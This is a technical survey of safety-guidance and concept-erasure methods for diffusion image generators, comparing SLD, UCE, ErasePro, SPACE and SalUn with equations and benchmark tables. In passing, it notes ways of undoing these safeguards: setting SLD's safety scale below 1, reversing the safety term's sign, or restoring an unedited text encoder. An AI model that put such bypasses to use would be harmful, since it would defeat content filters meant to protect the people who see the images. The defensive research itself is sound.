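Schramowski and colleagues call the threshold the most important parameter and recommend values from 0 to 0.03. They also recommend 5 to 20 warm-up steps and a scale between 100 and 3,000. Max's settings fall outside all three ranges. With its threshold of 1.0, nearly every element passes the test, so Max loses the selectivity that distinguishes SLD from simpler kinds of guidance.

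In the paper's examples, the Weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. It may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic images but leave it in oil paintings. Medium tends to put a naked figure in something like a bikini, and Strong and Max add progressively more clothing, up to a dress.

Using one text for every kind of harm is convenient but may weaken the guidance. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang (2026) computed a separate safety direction for each harmful category at each step and found that these directions diverged throughout denoising. A single text containing all the terms yields one direction, which has to be a compromise among the separate ones. SLD's guidance also lacks spatial focus. *Detect and Guide* (Li, 2025) addresses this by using the model's attention maps to locate nudity, blood or weapons, then applying SLD-style guidance according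 to the resulting map.

### The original test

Schramowski and colleagues used the same 20-term text for all seven I2P categories and generated ten images per prompt. They measured FID on 30,000 COCO images. For the ratings, they used DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts for comparing image generators, and three people judged each of 2,000 image pairs per setting.

| Setting | Inappropriate images on I2P | FID | SLD image rated better or equal in quality | SLD image rated better or equal in matching the caption |
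|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 39% | 14.43 | – | – |
| Negative prompt | 18% | – | – | – |
| SLD Weak | 29% | 15.81 | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| SLD Medium | 19% | 16.90 | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| SLD Strong | 13% | 18.28 | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| SLD Max | 9% | 18.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% |

The Max setting cut the share of inappropriate images by more than three quarters, to about the false-positive rate of the Q16 classifier. The Strong setting reduced the share from 35% to 9% for sexual content and from 40% to 10% for self-harm, but left it at 17% for violence and 20% for shocking content. In the worst batch a user could expect from 25 prompts, the share of inappropriate images was still 72% with Strong and 60% with Max, down from 96% without SLD.

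I2P is a favourable test for SLD, because 14 of the 20 terms in the unsafe-concept text were also among the search phrases used to collect the prompts, including "bodily fluids", "obscene gestures" and "vandalism". The overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result, because SLD also reduced unsafe content in two smaller experiments. On the toxic sentences that Schramowski and colleagues had rejected as test prompts, Strong reduced the share of inappropriate images from 40% to 10%. On the country prompts, such as "japanese body", it reduced the share with explicit nudity from 35% to 9.25% on average, and from over 75% to 12% for Japan. The countries whose prompts produced the most nudity without SLD still tended to produce the most with it (a rank correlation of 0.52), so SLD weakened the association without removing it.

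Image quality is harder to judge. FID rose by 30% from the base model to Max, while the ratings, which count ties in SLD's favour, showed no loss at any setting. As the guidance got stronger, raters moved from indifference towards preferring the SLD image. Schramowski and colleagues suspect this was because the pictures became more cheerful, with happier pets, for example. If so, SLD had changed harmless pictures, which a customer who wanted the original might consider damage even if raters liked the result.

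### Why not just use a negative prompt?

Most programs for Stable Diffusion accept a negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain. The sampler uses the prediction for this text in place of the empty-prompt prediction. An operator could enter the unsafe-concept text there and get much of SLD's effect with only two predictions per step.

The two methods are close relatives, as a little algebra shows. With the unsafe text as the negative prompt, the guidance sum is

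$$\epsilon_S + \alpha(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S) = \epsilon_\varnothing + \alpha(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing) - (\alpha-1)(\epsilon_S-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

SLD at Max has a weight of 1 almost everywhere, so without momentum its sum is

$$\epsilon_\varnothing + \alpha(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing) - \alpha(\epsilon_S-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the negative prompt subtracts 6.5 times the unsafe direction, and Max subtracts 7.5 times. Momentum can double Max's figure to 15. Schramowski and colleagues observed that Max often changes images much as a negative prompt does. Momentum is probably the main reason Max leaves 9% of images inappropriate, compared with 18% for the negative prompt.

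The paper's claim that negative prompts suppress less unsafe content than SLD holds only for SLD's Strong and Max settings. With Medium, 19% of images were still unsafe, which is no better than with the negative prompt, and Weak did much worse. For sexual content, the share was 12% with the negative prompt, 14% with Medium and 9% with Strong.

The better argument for SLD is that its threshold and warm-up let an operator choose how much to change the picture. A negative prompt acts on every element from the first step, so it always changes the picture substantially. Schramowski and colleagues illustrate this difference with example images but give no FID or ratings for the negative prompt, so the size of the advantage is unknown. SLD also leaves the negative prompt free for the user's own purposes, such as removing blur.

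### What SLD needs in order to work

SLD relies on what the model has already learned about the content to be avoided. If the model did not associate "nudity" with naked bodies, $\epsilon_S$ would hardly differ from $\epsilon_\varnothing$, leaving almost nothing to subtract. For this reason, Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data.

There is good evidence that the noise predictions contain the information SLD needs. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to tell 1,400 I2P prompts from 1,400 COCO captions using the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicted at step 5 of 50. It identified unsafe prompts with 91% accuracy when they were plainly worded and 94% when attackers had disguised them. Step 5 falls within the warm-up period of SLD's Strong setting, so the momentum can accumulate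 this information before the guidance starts. The result gives SLD only limited support, however. I2P prompts are often long requests for artworks while COCO captions describe everyday photographs, and the classifier may partly have learned that difference. It also learned from labelled examples, whereas SLD relies on a fixed comparison with one piece of text.

Partial filtering of the training data doesn't seem to remove this knowledge. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual images, Max still reduced the share of inappropriate images in the sexual category from 29% to 5%. Across all I2P categories, the share fell from 40% to 10%, no better than the 9% on version 1.4. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that filtering and SLD work best together, but their figures support this only for nudity.

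SLD also works only while the operator controls the sampler. According to Hugging Face's documentation, setting the safety scale below 1 turns off the guidance in the Diffusers version, so a user with the weights can disable it by changing one argument. Schramowski and colleagues note that someone could also reverse the sign of the safety term to steer every image towards unsafe content.

The third prediction adds computation to every image, since fifty steps take 150 U-Net evaluations instead of 100. A method that edits the weights adds none once the edit is done. For a company that generates millions of images a day, the third prediction raises the largest computing cost by 50%. SLD also requires a sampler that runs classifier-free guidance, which complicates its use on Flux.

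### Adding SLD to a model that has already unlearned

In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found that combining SLD with unlearning often added little protection, even though SLD acts on the sampler and unlearning acts on the weights.

They began with DUO, a 2024 method that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pairs of unsafe and safe images. They trained four versions with different values of a parameter $\beta$, where a lower value means more aggressive unlearning and larger changes to other images. They then added SLD Medium to each version, replacing its standard text with 17 sexual terms for nudity or four terms for violence. The nudity test used 95 adversarial prompts, with NudeNet as the detector. The violence test used Q16 as the detector and 150 I2P prompts that almost always produce images it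 flags. The table gives the percentage of images that the detector classified as safe.

| DUO's $\beta$ | Nudity: DUO | Nudity: DUO + SLD | Violence: DUO | Violence: DUO + SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 60.7 | 56.0 |
| 500 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 75.3 | 77.3 |
| 1,000 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 61.3 | 76.0 |
| 2,000 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 58.0 |

For nudity, SLD's largest gain was about five images out of 95, which could be due to chance. With $\beta$ at 2,000, adding SLD to DUO lowered the similarity to the base model's pictures (one minus LPIPS) from 0.80 to 0.78 and raised the share of safe images to only 48.4%. DUO alone at $\beta = 1{,}000$ changed the pictures about as much and reached 71.6%, so unlearning a little more would have worked far better than adding SLD.

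The violence results don't fit the paper's title. Adding SLD to DUO raised the share of safe images by 15 points at $\beta = 1{,}000$ and by 39 points at $\beta = 2{,}000$. Shin and colleagues call the improvement marginal because they compare methods at equal similarity to the base model, where part of the gain disappears but some remains. DUO with SLD at $\beta = 1{,}000$ was about as safe as DUO alone at $\beta = 500$ (76.0% against 75.3%) and kept the images much closer to the originals (similarity of 0.78 against 0.63). SLD can evidently still help when the unlearning was mild.

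They think the failures occur because an unlearned model no longer responds to the words but can still generate the content in other ways. In SLD's terms, $\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing$ has shrunk to almost zero. To test this, they replaced the unsafe-concept text with an artificial text vector, optimised until the unlearned model associated it with a set of images from the base model (77 for nudity, 150 for violence). This took about 15 minutes per model. With the vector, SLD raised the safe share on all four models to between 93.7% and 100% for nudity and between 62.0% and 88.0% for violence, so the guidance mechanism still worked once it had a usable description of the concept. The vector also changed the pictures more than the ordinary text did. For nudity at $\beta = 1{,}000$, similarity fell from 0.74 to 0.63.

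DUO is the only unlearning method in the experiment, so the result may not carry over to UCE or SalUn. The formulas suggest that adding SLD to an ESD-trained model would push the image back towards the concept ESD removed. ESD trains the prediction for the erased concept to lie on the opposite side of the no-prompt prediction, so in a successfully trained model $\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing$ points away from the concept, and SLD subtracts that difference. The combination therefore needs testing before use.

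### Which setting to use as a baseline

Reports that cite "SLD" should name the setting, because SLD can leave 29% or 9% of I2P images inappropriate depending on which one is used. A new method that scores 12% on the same test would do much better than Medium but worse than Max. Software defaults add to the ambiguity. The Diffusers version uses Medium by default, while eval-learn, a toolkit for evaluating concept removal, defaults to the Max values, a scale of 5,000 and no warm-up.

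The same preset name can refer to different settings. The paper gives Weak a scale of 200, but the library source code in *diffusers 源码解析 五十* gives it a scale of 20. An element with a difference of −0.01 therefore gets full weight under the paper's Weak but a weight of 0.2 under the library's.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny et al., 2026) compares SLD's Max setting with twelve other methods and reports every parameter. Each method removed dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. When the prompt named the removed object, 99.6% of SLD's images did not show it. When the prompt only hinted at the object, such as a jockey at a racetrack for a horse, it appeared in 0.5% of images, the lowest rate of all thirteen methods. But the model's success at drawing close relatives, such as donkeys after the removal of horses, fell to 58.8%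 of its original level. Because the threshold is effectively off, Max pushes a donkey away from "horse" in nearly every element. The small rise in FID from Strong to Max in the original test does not reflect this kind of damage.

Strong is the best single preset for a baseline because it suppresses more unsafe content than the other two presets within the recommended ranges, and Medium alone is too easy to beat. A paper that claims better suppression than SLD should also run Max, which requires generating more images but no training.

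Reports of experiments should also include the unsafe-concept text, because a list of 17 sexual terms and the general list of 20 give different guidance on the same nudity prompts. They should include the software version as well, because Hugging Face has deprecated the SLD pipeline and no longer tests it. It advises anyone who has trouble with the pipeline to reinstall the last release that supported it.

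## Unified Concept Editing: rewriting the text-reading weights in one calculation

UCE edits the model's weights once, instead of steering every generation as SLD does. It calculates the new weights as the exact solution to a linear algebra problem, without training images or running the U-Net. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents UCE as a single tool for erasing artists' styles and objects, suppressing nudity, and reducing gender and racial bias in pictures of professions.

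### The objective and its solution

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, each with a key matrix and a value matrix. These 32 matrices take only text vectors as input and make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. UCE recalculates each matrix separately by the same rule.

Let $W_{old}$ be one of these matrices. The text encoder turns each concept's name into a vector. The vectors of the concepts to edit form the columns of a matrix $A$, and those of the preservation set form the columns of $B$. For each edited concept the operator picks a target output, usually what the old matrix returns for some harmless text, and these targets form the columns of $V$. The new matrix $W$ minimises

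$$L(W)=\|WA-V\|_F^2+\|WB-W_{old}B\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries.

The first term grows when an edited concept misses its target, and the second when a preserved concept moves. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

$$(WA-V)A^T+(WB-W_{old}B)B^T=0.$$

Moving the terms without $W$ to the right and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

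$$W=\big(VA^T+W_{old}BB^T\big)\big(AA^T+BB^T\big)^{-1}.$$

The loss is convex, so this point is its minimum. Gandikota and colleagues report that an edit takes under a minute. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) measured about five seconds of preparation and half a second per concept on the newer models Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. When a name has several tokens, UCE matches the last token of the name to the last token of the target text.

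### The regulariser, and the earlier method TIME

The formula works only if the second bracket has an inverse. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the text vectors have 768 components, so the bracket is a 768 × 768 matrix, and each concept's vector $c$ adds a rank-one product $cc^T$ to it. With fewer than 768 concepts on the two lists, the bracket has no inverse and infinitely many matrices fit equally well. UCE therefore also preserves the 768 unit vectors $(1,0,0,\dots)$, $(0,1,0,\dots)$, $\dots$. Their products sum to the identity matrix, so preserving them with weight $\lambda$ adds $\lambda\|W-W_{old}\|_F^2$ to the loss, a penalty on the squared change in every entry of the matrix. This regulariser makes the solution unique and keeps it close to the old weights.

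If the preservation set is otherwise empty, the formula is the same as that of TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing). *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME to change the details a model generates by default when the prompt doesn't specify them. To make roses blue by default, TIME maps the vectors for "a pack of roses" to the outputs for "a pack of blue roses". The edit took about 0.4 seconds with $\lambda=0.1$.

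TIME's weakness was that it also changed neighbouring concepts. Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, such as making dogs green. Related prompts, such as "a puppy", followed the edit in 69.04% of images. Prompts that the edit should not have affected, such as "a cat", gave the expected result in only 68.34% of images, down from 90.13% before editing. FID on COCO captions did not reveal this problem, as it improved slightly from 12.67 to 12.10.

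The regulariser can't prevent this because it protects every direction in the text space equally, including those that prompts never use. A preservation set lets the operator protect cats specifically. In the UCE paper's test on 35 professions, the average deviation from an equal gender split was 0.67 for the base model and 0.44 after editing with TIME. Adding a preservation set to TIME lowered it to 0.31. The full UCE procedure also adjusts the strength of each edit and moves each finished profession into the preservation set, which lowered the deviation to 0.22.

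### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose text vectors have two components and the old matrix is the identity, so every concept's output equals its input. The operator wants to send the concept $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and preserve $(0.6,0.8)$. Without a regulariser, the two brackets of the solution are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\1.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\-0.75&2.125\end{pmatrix},$$

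and their product is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and leaves $(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged, so it meets both requirements exactly. But it also moves a third concept, $(0,1)$, which is on neither list, to $(0.75,0.25)$, so that concept now produces mostly what the erased concept used to produce.

Adding the regulariser protects the third concept at the expense of the other two:

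| $\lambda$ | Edited concept $(1,0)$, target $(0,1)$ | Preserved concept $(0.6,0.8)$ | Unlisted concept $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 0.1 | (0.13, 0.87) | (0.53, 0.87) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.44, 0.96) | (0.13, 0.87) |

At $\lambda=1$ the unlisted concept has nearly recovered, but the edit is less than half complete and the preserved concept has drifted. The operator could instead add $(0,1)$ to the preservation set, but a two-by-two matrix can't meet three independent constraints, so none of the three concepts would map exactly to its target.

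A formula from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, gives the size of these side effects. If $c$ is the only edited concept, $v^*$ its target and $N$ the matrix that UCE inverts, the output for any text vector $x$ changes by

$$(W-W_{old})\,x=(v^*-W_{old}\,c)\,(c^TN^{-1}x).$$

Every word therefore moves along the same line, by an amount set by the factor $c^TN^{-1}x$, which measures how strongly the word correlates with the edited concept. In the example without a regulariser, this factor is 1 for the edited concept, 0 for the preserved one and −0.75 for the unlisted one, so the unlisted concept moves three quarters as far as the edited one, in the opposite direction.

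Zhang and colleagues use the formula to argue that UCE can disturb even the concepts on its preservation list. A preserved concept does not change if there is no regulariser and the edited vector is not a combination of the preserved vectors. In practice, however, UCE nearly always needs the regulariser, and a long preservation list can span the whole text space, so their warning usually applies.

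### Choosing the target

To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues map the artist's name to the output for "art". The name then still prompts the model to produce artwork, but not in that artist's style. For nudity, they map the word to the output for the empty prompt, so it has roughly the same effect as no text.

This makes the word "nudity" neutral but, unlike SLD and ESD, does not push the picture away from naked bodies. If the rest of the prompt leads to a nude figure, the edited word does nothing to prevent it. A paper that uses UCE as a baseline should report the target, because mapping "naked" to "clothed" can give very different results from mapping "nudity" to nothing.

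### What the original experiments found

On the 4,703 I2P prompts, UCE reduced the number of images that NudeNet classified as nude by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. It also changed harmless images less. On COCO captions, its LPIPS distance from the base model's images was 0.12, against 0.23 for ESD-u, and its CLIP score was 31.26, against 30.45 for ESD-u and 31.32 for the base model. Because UCE also removed less nudity, these figures don't show which method would alter harmless images less if both removed the same amount. The paper that introduced ESD-u reported a reduction of 83% rather than 64%, so the two papers' figures can't be combined.

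Gandikota and colleagues attribute the gap in nudity removal to the choice of layers. UCE performed about as well as ESD-x, which also edits only cross-attention. The number of edits also mattered, since a model that combined the nudity edit with style erasure and the debiasing of professions reduced nudity by 58%, nine percentage points more than the nudity edit alone.

The results for objects were much stronger. The test used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photograph collection, and erased one class at a time. A classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of UCE's images, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u and 78.2% for the base model. Recognition of the other nine classes was 79.8%, slightly above the base model's 78.2%, while ESD-u lowered it to 63.2%. Recognition of churches, which ESD-u had mostly failed to remove, fell from 73.8% to 8.4%. When UCE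 erased all ten classes in one calculation, recognition of the erased objects was 4.0% and the COCO CLIP score was 31.02. The single-object edits used no preservation set, so they are equivalent to TIME's formula with a different target.

A later rerun by Zhang and colleagues was less favourable to UCE. They merged near-identical labels, such as "cassette player" and "tape player", so that a correct picture classified under a neighbouring label still counted as a failure to erase. With UCE, the erased class was still recognised 7.8% of the time, and recognition of the other classes fell by 6.7 percentage points. Most of the remaining recognition came from golf balls, which were recognised 56% of the time, compared with 0.8% in the original paper. The rerun mapped "golf ball" to "sphere", but Zhang and colleagues' own method reached 0% with the same target, so the target alone probably doesn't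 explain the result. UCE's last-token rule may have contributed, although UCE erased chain saws and French horns completely under the same rule.

### How many edits the weights can take

To find UCE's limits, Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists from the model and preserved the rest. They then measured the images it generated from COCO captions.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
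|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

"Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" concludes that UCE can erase up to 100 artists before it damages the model. FID supports this, but by then the CLIP score has fallen by 1.2 points, and the LPIPS of 0.30 is higher than ESD-u's after removing nudity. At 500 artists the model no longer follows ordinary captions. The cause could be erasing more artists or preserving fewer, and the test doesn't separate the two because each additional erased artist is also one fewer preserved. Limited capacity may also contribute. A matrix that reads 768-component vectors can't in general satisfy 1,000 separate constraints,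 so the solution has to compromise even before the regulariser has any effect.

A second test held the number of erased artists at ten and varied the size of the preservation set. Interference with 100 artists on neither list almost vanished once the set contained at least 500 names. This result is useful for erasing styles, but it doesn't show what to preserve when removing nudity, where the related words at risk are those for skin, bodies and clothing.

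Kumar and colleagues removed up to ten styles from each of four recent models, either all at once or one after another. UCE's combined score for removal and retention dropped sharply in the one-by-one runs, which they attribute to errors accumulating over repeated edits. Each new calculation uses the already edited matrix as its $W_{old}$, so it preserves whatever earlier edits did to other concepts. The calculation is quick, so an operator who keeps a copy of the base weights can avoid this by recalculating from them with the full list of concepts each time.

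### Where the assumptions fail

UCE targets a concept by its name, but a prompt such as "a man is taking a shower" can lead to nudity without naming it. The edit still has some effect on such prompts, because any text vector that correlates with "nudity" moves partway to the new target. This side effect also damages related concepts that should be kept, so a preservation set long enough to prevent that damage will also weaken the edit's effect on prompts that don't name the concept.

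Even when a prompt names the concept, its vector may not be the one that UCE edited. The text encoder computes each token's vector from the token's position and the words before it, so "naked" has a different vector in a long description than in the short phrase used for the calculation. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the same reason, pictures of preserved concepts still changed a little under their own method, even though it leaves the listed vectors mathematically untouched.

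In *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used UCE to map "naked" to "clothed", then generated 200 images from ten prompts that explicitly mentioned nakedness. CLIP still recognised nakedness in 99% of them, compared with 100% for the base model. When UCE mapped "nudity" to the empty prompt instead, it cut NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts on I2P from 1,234 to 372. I2P prompts often only imply nudity, so UCE did better on what should have been the harder test. The two edits differ in both the word erased and its replacement, so the cause is unclear, but a single UCE result for nudity is weak evidence of how other versions of the edit will perform.

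The second assumption is that a linear change to what the U-Net reads is enough. UCE doesn't change the layers that draw bodies, so any text vector that the edit doesn't redirect can still activate them. Model size also seems to matter. Novello and Tonello found UCE much weaker on Stable Diffusion XL, whose key and value matrices contain 340 million parameters, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. They suggest that in matrices this large, the information about a concept is spread too widely for UCE's many tiny changes to remove it.

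### ErasePro: exact alignment, starting in the text encoder

Chen and colleagues blame UCE's failures on the regulariser, which stops the edited concept short of its target. Their method, ErasePro, turns the target into a strict constraint and minimises the change in the weights subject to it. If the columns of $X$ are the vectors of the concepts to erase and those of $Y$ the vectors of their replacements, the solution is

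$$W=W_{old}+W_{old}(Y-X)(X^TX)^{-1}X^T.$$

In the two-dimensional example, this gives a matrix with rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The matrix maps the edited concept exactly to $(0,1)$ and leaves the unlisted $(0,1)$ in place, but it moves $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(0,1.4)$ because the objective has no preservation set.

Removing the shortfall may matter less than Chen and colleagues suggest. For one concept with vector $x$, the regularised formula leaves a fraction $\lambda/(\|x\|^2+\lambda)$ of the gap. At $\lambda=1$, that is half the gap for a vector of length 1 but only about 1% for a vector of length 10. ErasePro's other change may therefore account for much of its improvement. ErasePro edits the model layer by layer, starting in the text encoder and recomputing the vectors after each edit, until it reaches the U-Net's cross-attention. By then the vectors for the two concepts are already close, so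 the matrices that UCE would have changed heavily need only a small correction. Chen and colleagues found that a disturbance to a cross-attention block made the model fail, while the same disturbance to the encoder's first layer only mildly degraded images.

They tested a weaker and a stronger version against UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, mapping "nudity" to the empty prompt in each case.

| Model | Exposed parts detected on I2P | Female breasts | Male genitalia | FID on COCO |
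|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1,234 | 391 | 15 | 26.06 |
| UCE | 372 | 83 | 14 | 27.94 |
| ErasePro, weaker | 224 | 59 | 15 | 27.33 |
| ErasePro, stronger | 180 | 33 | 9 | 29.64 |

The weaker version beats UCE on both removal and FID, while the stronger one removes more but lowers image quality. UCE ran with its default of no preserved concepts, so a tuned version of UCE might have kept more quality. Detections of male genitalia hardly declined except under the stronger version. The counts are small and may include false detections, but they suggest that these models mostly associate "nudity" with naked women.

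On objects and characters, UCE had an average failure rate of 14.8% across six edits. All of these failures came from one edit, turning "man" into "dog", where it failed 88.5% of the time. ErasePro failed on none of the six, but much of its edit sits in the text encoder. This is a drawback for public releases, because a user can replace the edited encoder with the original, which is freely available.

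### SPACE and other changes to the formula

Novello and Tonello designed SPACE for larger models. It keeps UCE's objective, including the regulariser, and adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $W$, which favours matrices with many zeros. The penalty also rules out a one-step solution, so SPACE repeats a short calculation, typically 1,000 times. Each round takes a gradient step on the UCE objective, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. The process takes under two minutes and leaves 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights at zero.

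On 142 I2P prompts about nudity, UCE lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's failure rate from 66.9% to 39.4%, SPACE lowered it to 21.1%, and a sparser version of SPACE lowered it to 2.8%. On Stable Diffusion XL, UCE reduced the number of nude images from 61 to 37, and SPACE reduced it to 16. The gain comes from the sparsity, since the same iterations without the sparsity penalty failed to erase Van Gogh's style, and giving more weight to the erasure term in plain UCE didn't help either.

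Results for Juggernaut-XL, a model derived from Stable Diffusion XL, show the drawbacks of the sparsity. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is measured on prompts without nudity, and lower is better.

| Method | Images with nudity on I2P | KID |
|---|---|---|
| Juggernaut-XL, unedited | 78 | – |
| UCE | 55 | 0.004 |
| SPACE, penalty 0.025 | 48 | 0.004 |
| SPACE, penalty 0.03 | 30 | 0.006 |
| SPACE, penalty 0.04 | 19 | 0.011 |

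At the same KID as UCE, SPACE removes only seven more images. Its large reductions come with larger changes to harmless pictures. This is expected from the objective, because the penalty applies to the weights themselves rather than to their change, so it also deletes weights unrelated to nudity.

The artist results show the same problem more clearly. After SPACE had erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL, a CLIP-based classifier still recognised his style in 72% of the relevant images, down from 100%. Recognition of Picasso's style, which was not a target, fell from 100% to 58%. UCE barely affected Picasso (98%), but it left Van Gogh at 86%. Novello and Tonello describe SPACE as having the best balance between erasure and preservation, which is hard to reconcile with its reducing recognition of Picasso's style more than Van Gogh's.

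Two other successors focus on preservation. The method of Zhang and colleagues allows only changes that have no effect on the preserved vectors, then fits the target as closely as it can. In their rerun on Stable Diffusion 1.4, recognition of erased objects fell to 0.8%, while recognition of the other classes fell by 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. In the two-dimensional example, though, this rule gives the same matrix as UCE without a regulariser, and the unlisted concept still moves to $(0.75,0.25)$. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, multiply the old matrix by a rotation instead of adding a correction. A rotation keeps the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them, which they argue the model needs to keep drawing everything else. Their method erases 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

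## SalUn: retraining only the weights most tied to the concept

UCE edits the key and value matrices because the prompt enters the U-Net there. SalUn instead chooses which weights to change by measuring how sensitive the model's error on the unwanted images is to each one. It freezes the less sensitive half and fine-tunes the other half until the unwanted prompt produces roughly what a harmless prompt would. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, SalUn can change about 430 million weights, more than twenty times as many as UCE edits.

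### Random labelling

SalUn builds on random labelling, an older method for making an image classifier forget. The developer gives each picture in the forget set a wrong label and continues training. To make a classifier forget airplanes, for example, the developer trains it on pictures of airplanes labelled as frogs or trucks until it stops recognising airplanes.

When Fan and colleagues used random labelling to remove airplanes from their small CIFAR-10 generator, its pictures of other classes got worse too. When they fine-tuned on the remain set alone, the generator kept producing airplanes. They therefore kept random labelling but let it change fewer weights. The "Sal" in SalUn refers to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. SalUn makes a similar map of the generator's weights.

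### The mask

Before any retraining, the program runs the base model on the forget images with their prompt and computes the ordinary training loss $\ell$, the squared error of the noise prediction. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast this loss would change if the weight moved slightly. The mask keeps the weights with the largest gradients, whatever their sign:

$$m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \left|\dfrac{\partial \ell(\theta;D_f)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|_{\theta=\theta_o}\ge\gamma\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

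Here $\theta_o$ stands for the base model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $\gamma$ for the threshold. Fan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the median, so half the weights pass. The program computes the mask once and uses it throughout the fine-tuning. At each step it multiplies the gradient of the fine-tuning loss $L$ by the mask, element by element, before changing the weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(m\odot\nabla_\theta L\big),$$

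where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Weights with a mask value of 0 keep their original values exactly.

For example, a model might have only four weights and a learning rate of 0.1, with gradients on the forget set of absolute sizes 0.02, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.04. The median is 0.07, so SalUn retrains only the second and third weights, whose gradients exceed it.

| Weight | Starting value | Gradient on the forget set | Mask | Gradient of the fine-tuning loss | Value after one step |
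|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.20 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.20 |

The first weight stays frozen even though the fine-tuning loss would have moved it further than the second. This can happen because the mask and the fine-tuning use different losses. The mask shows where the model is sensitive to pictures of the concept, but changing those weights may not be the most efficient way to remove the concept.

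Fan and colleagues also tried a softer version, which replaces the mask with a penalty on the total absolute change in the weights. It performed no better and requires tuning the penalty's strength.

### The fine-tuning loss

A generator has no labels to scramble, so SalUn swaps prompts instead. Let $c$ be the unwanted prompt, $c'$ a different one and $D_r$ the remain set. The loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\right\|_2^2\right]+\beta\,\ell(\theta;D_r).$$

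For the first term, the program adds noise to a forget image and has the model predict that noise twice, once for each prompt. Training brings the two predictions together, so the model treats "nude" as if the prompt had asked for clothes. ESD pushes the concept's prediction to the opposite side of the no-prompt prediction, whereas SalUn moves it to another prompt's prediction. The second term is ordinary training on the remain set, with weight $\beta$. The loss doesn't depend on the U-Net, so researchers can also run SalUn on Flux by replacing noise predictions with velocity predictions.

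Both predictions in the first term come from the model in training, and the paper doesn't specify which of them stays fixed, so an implementer has to decide. If the gradient flows through both, the model can lower the loss by making clothed people more naked as well as by making naked people more clothed. The remain term works against this, but it is safer to block the gradient through the prediction for $c'$, so that only the prediction for the unwanted prompt moves towards the other. Taking the prediction for $c'$ from a frozen copy of the base model would also work, and would stop the target from drifting as the shared weights change.

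The paper's text and formula also describe slightly different losses. The text pairs the unwanted prompt with an image that does not show the concept, while the formula uses forget images and changes only the prompt. Reimplementations could therefore train on different images, depending on which description they follow.

### The recipe for nudity

The nudity recipe uses no outside images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates both sets itself.

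| Ingredient | Setting |
|---|---|
| Forget set | 800 images from "a photo of a nude person" |
| Remain set | 800 images from "a photo of a person wearing clothes" |
| Replacement prompt $c'$ | The remain set's prompt |
| Mask | From the forget prompt, with half the weights frozen |
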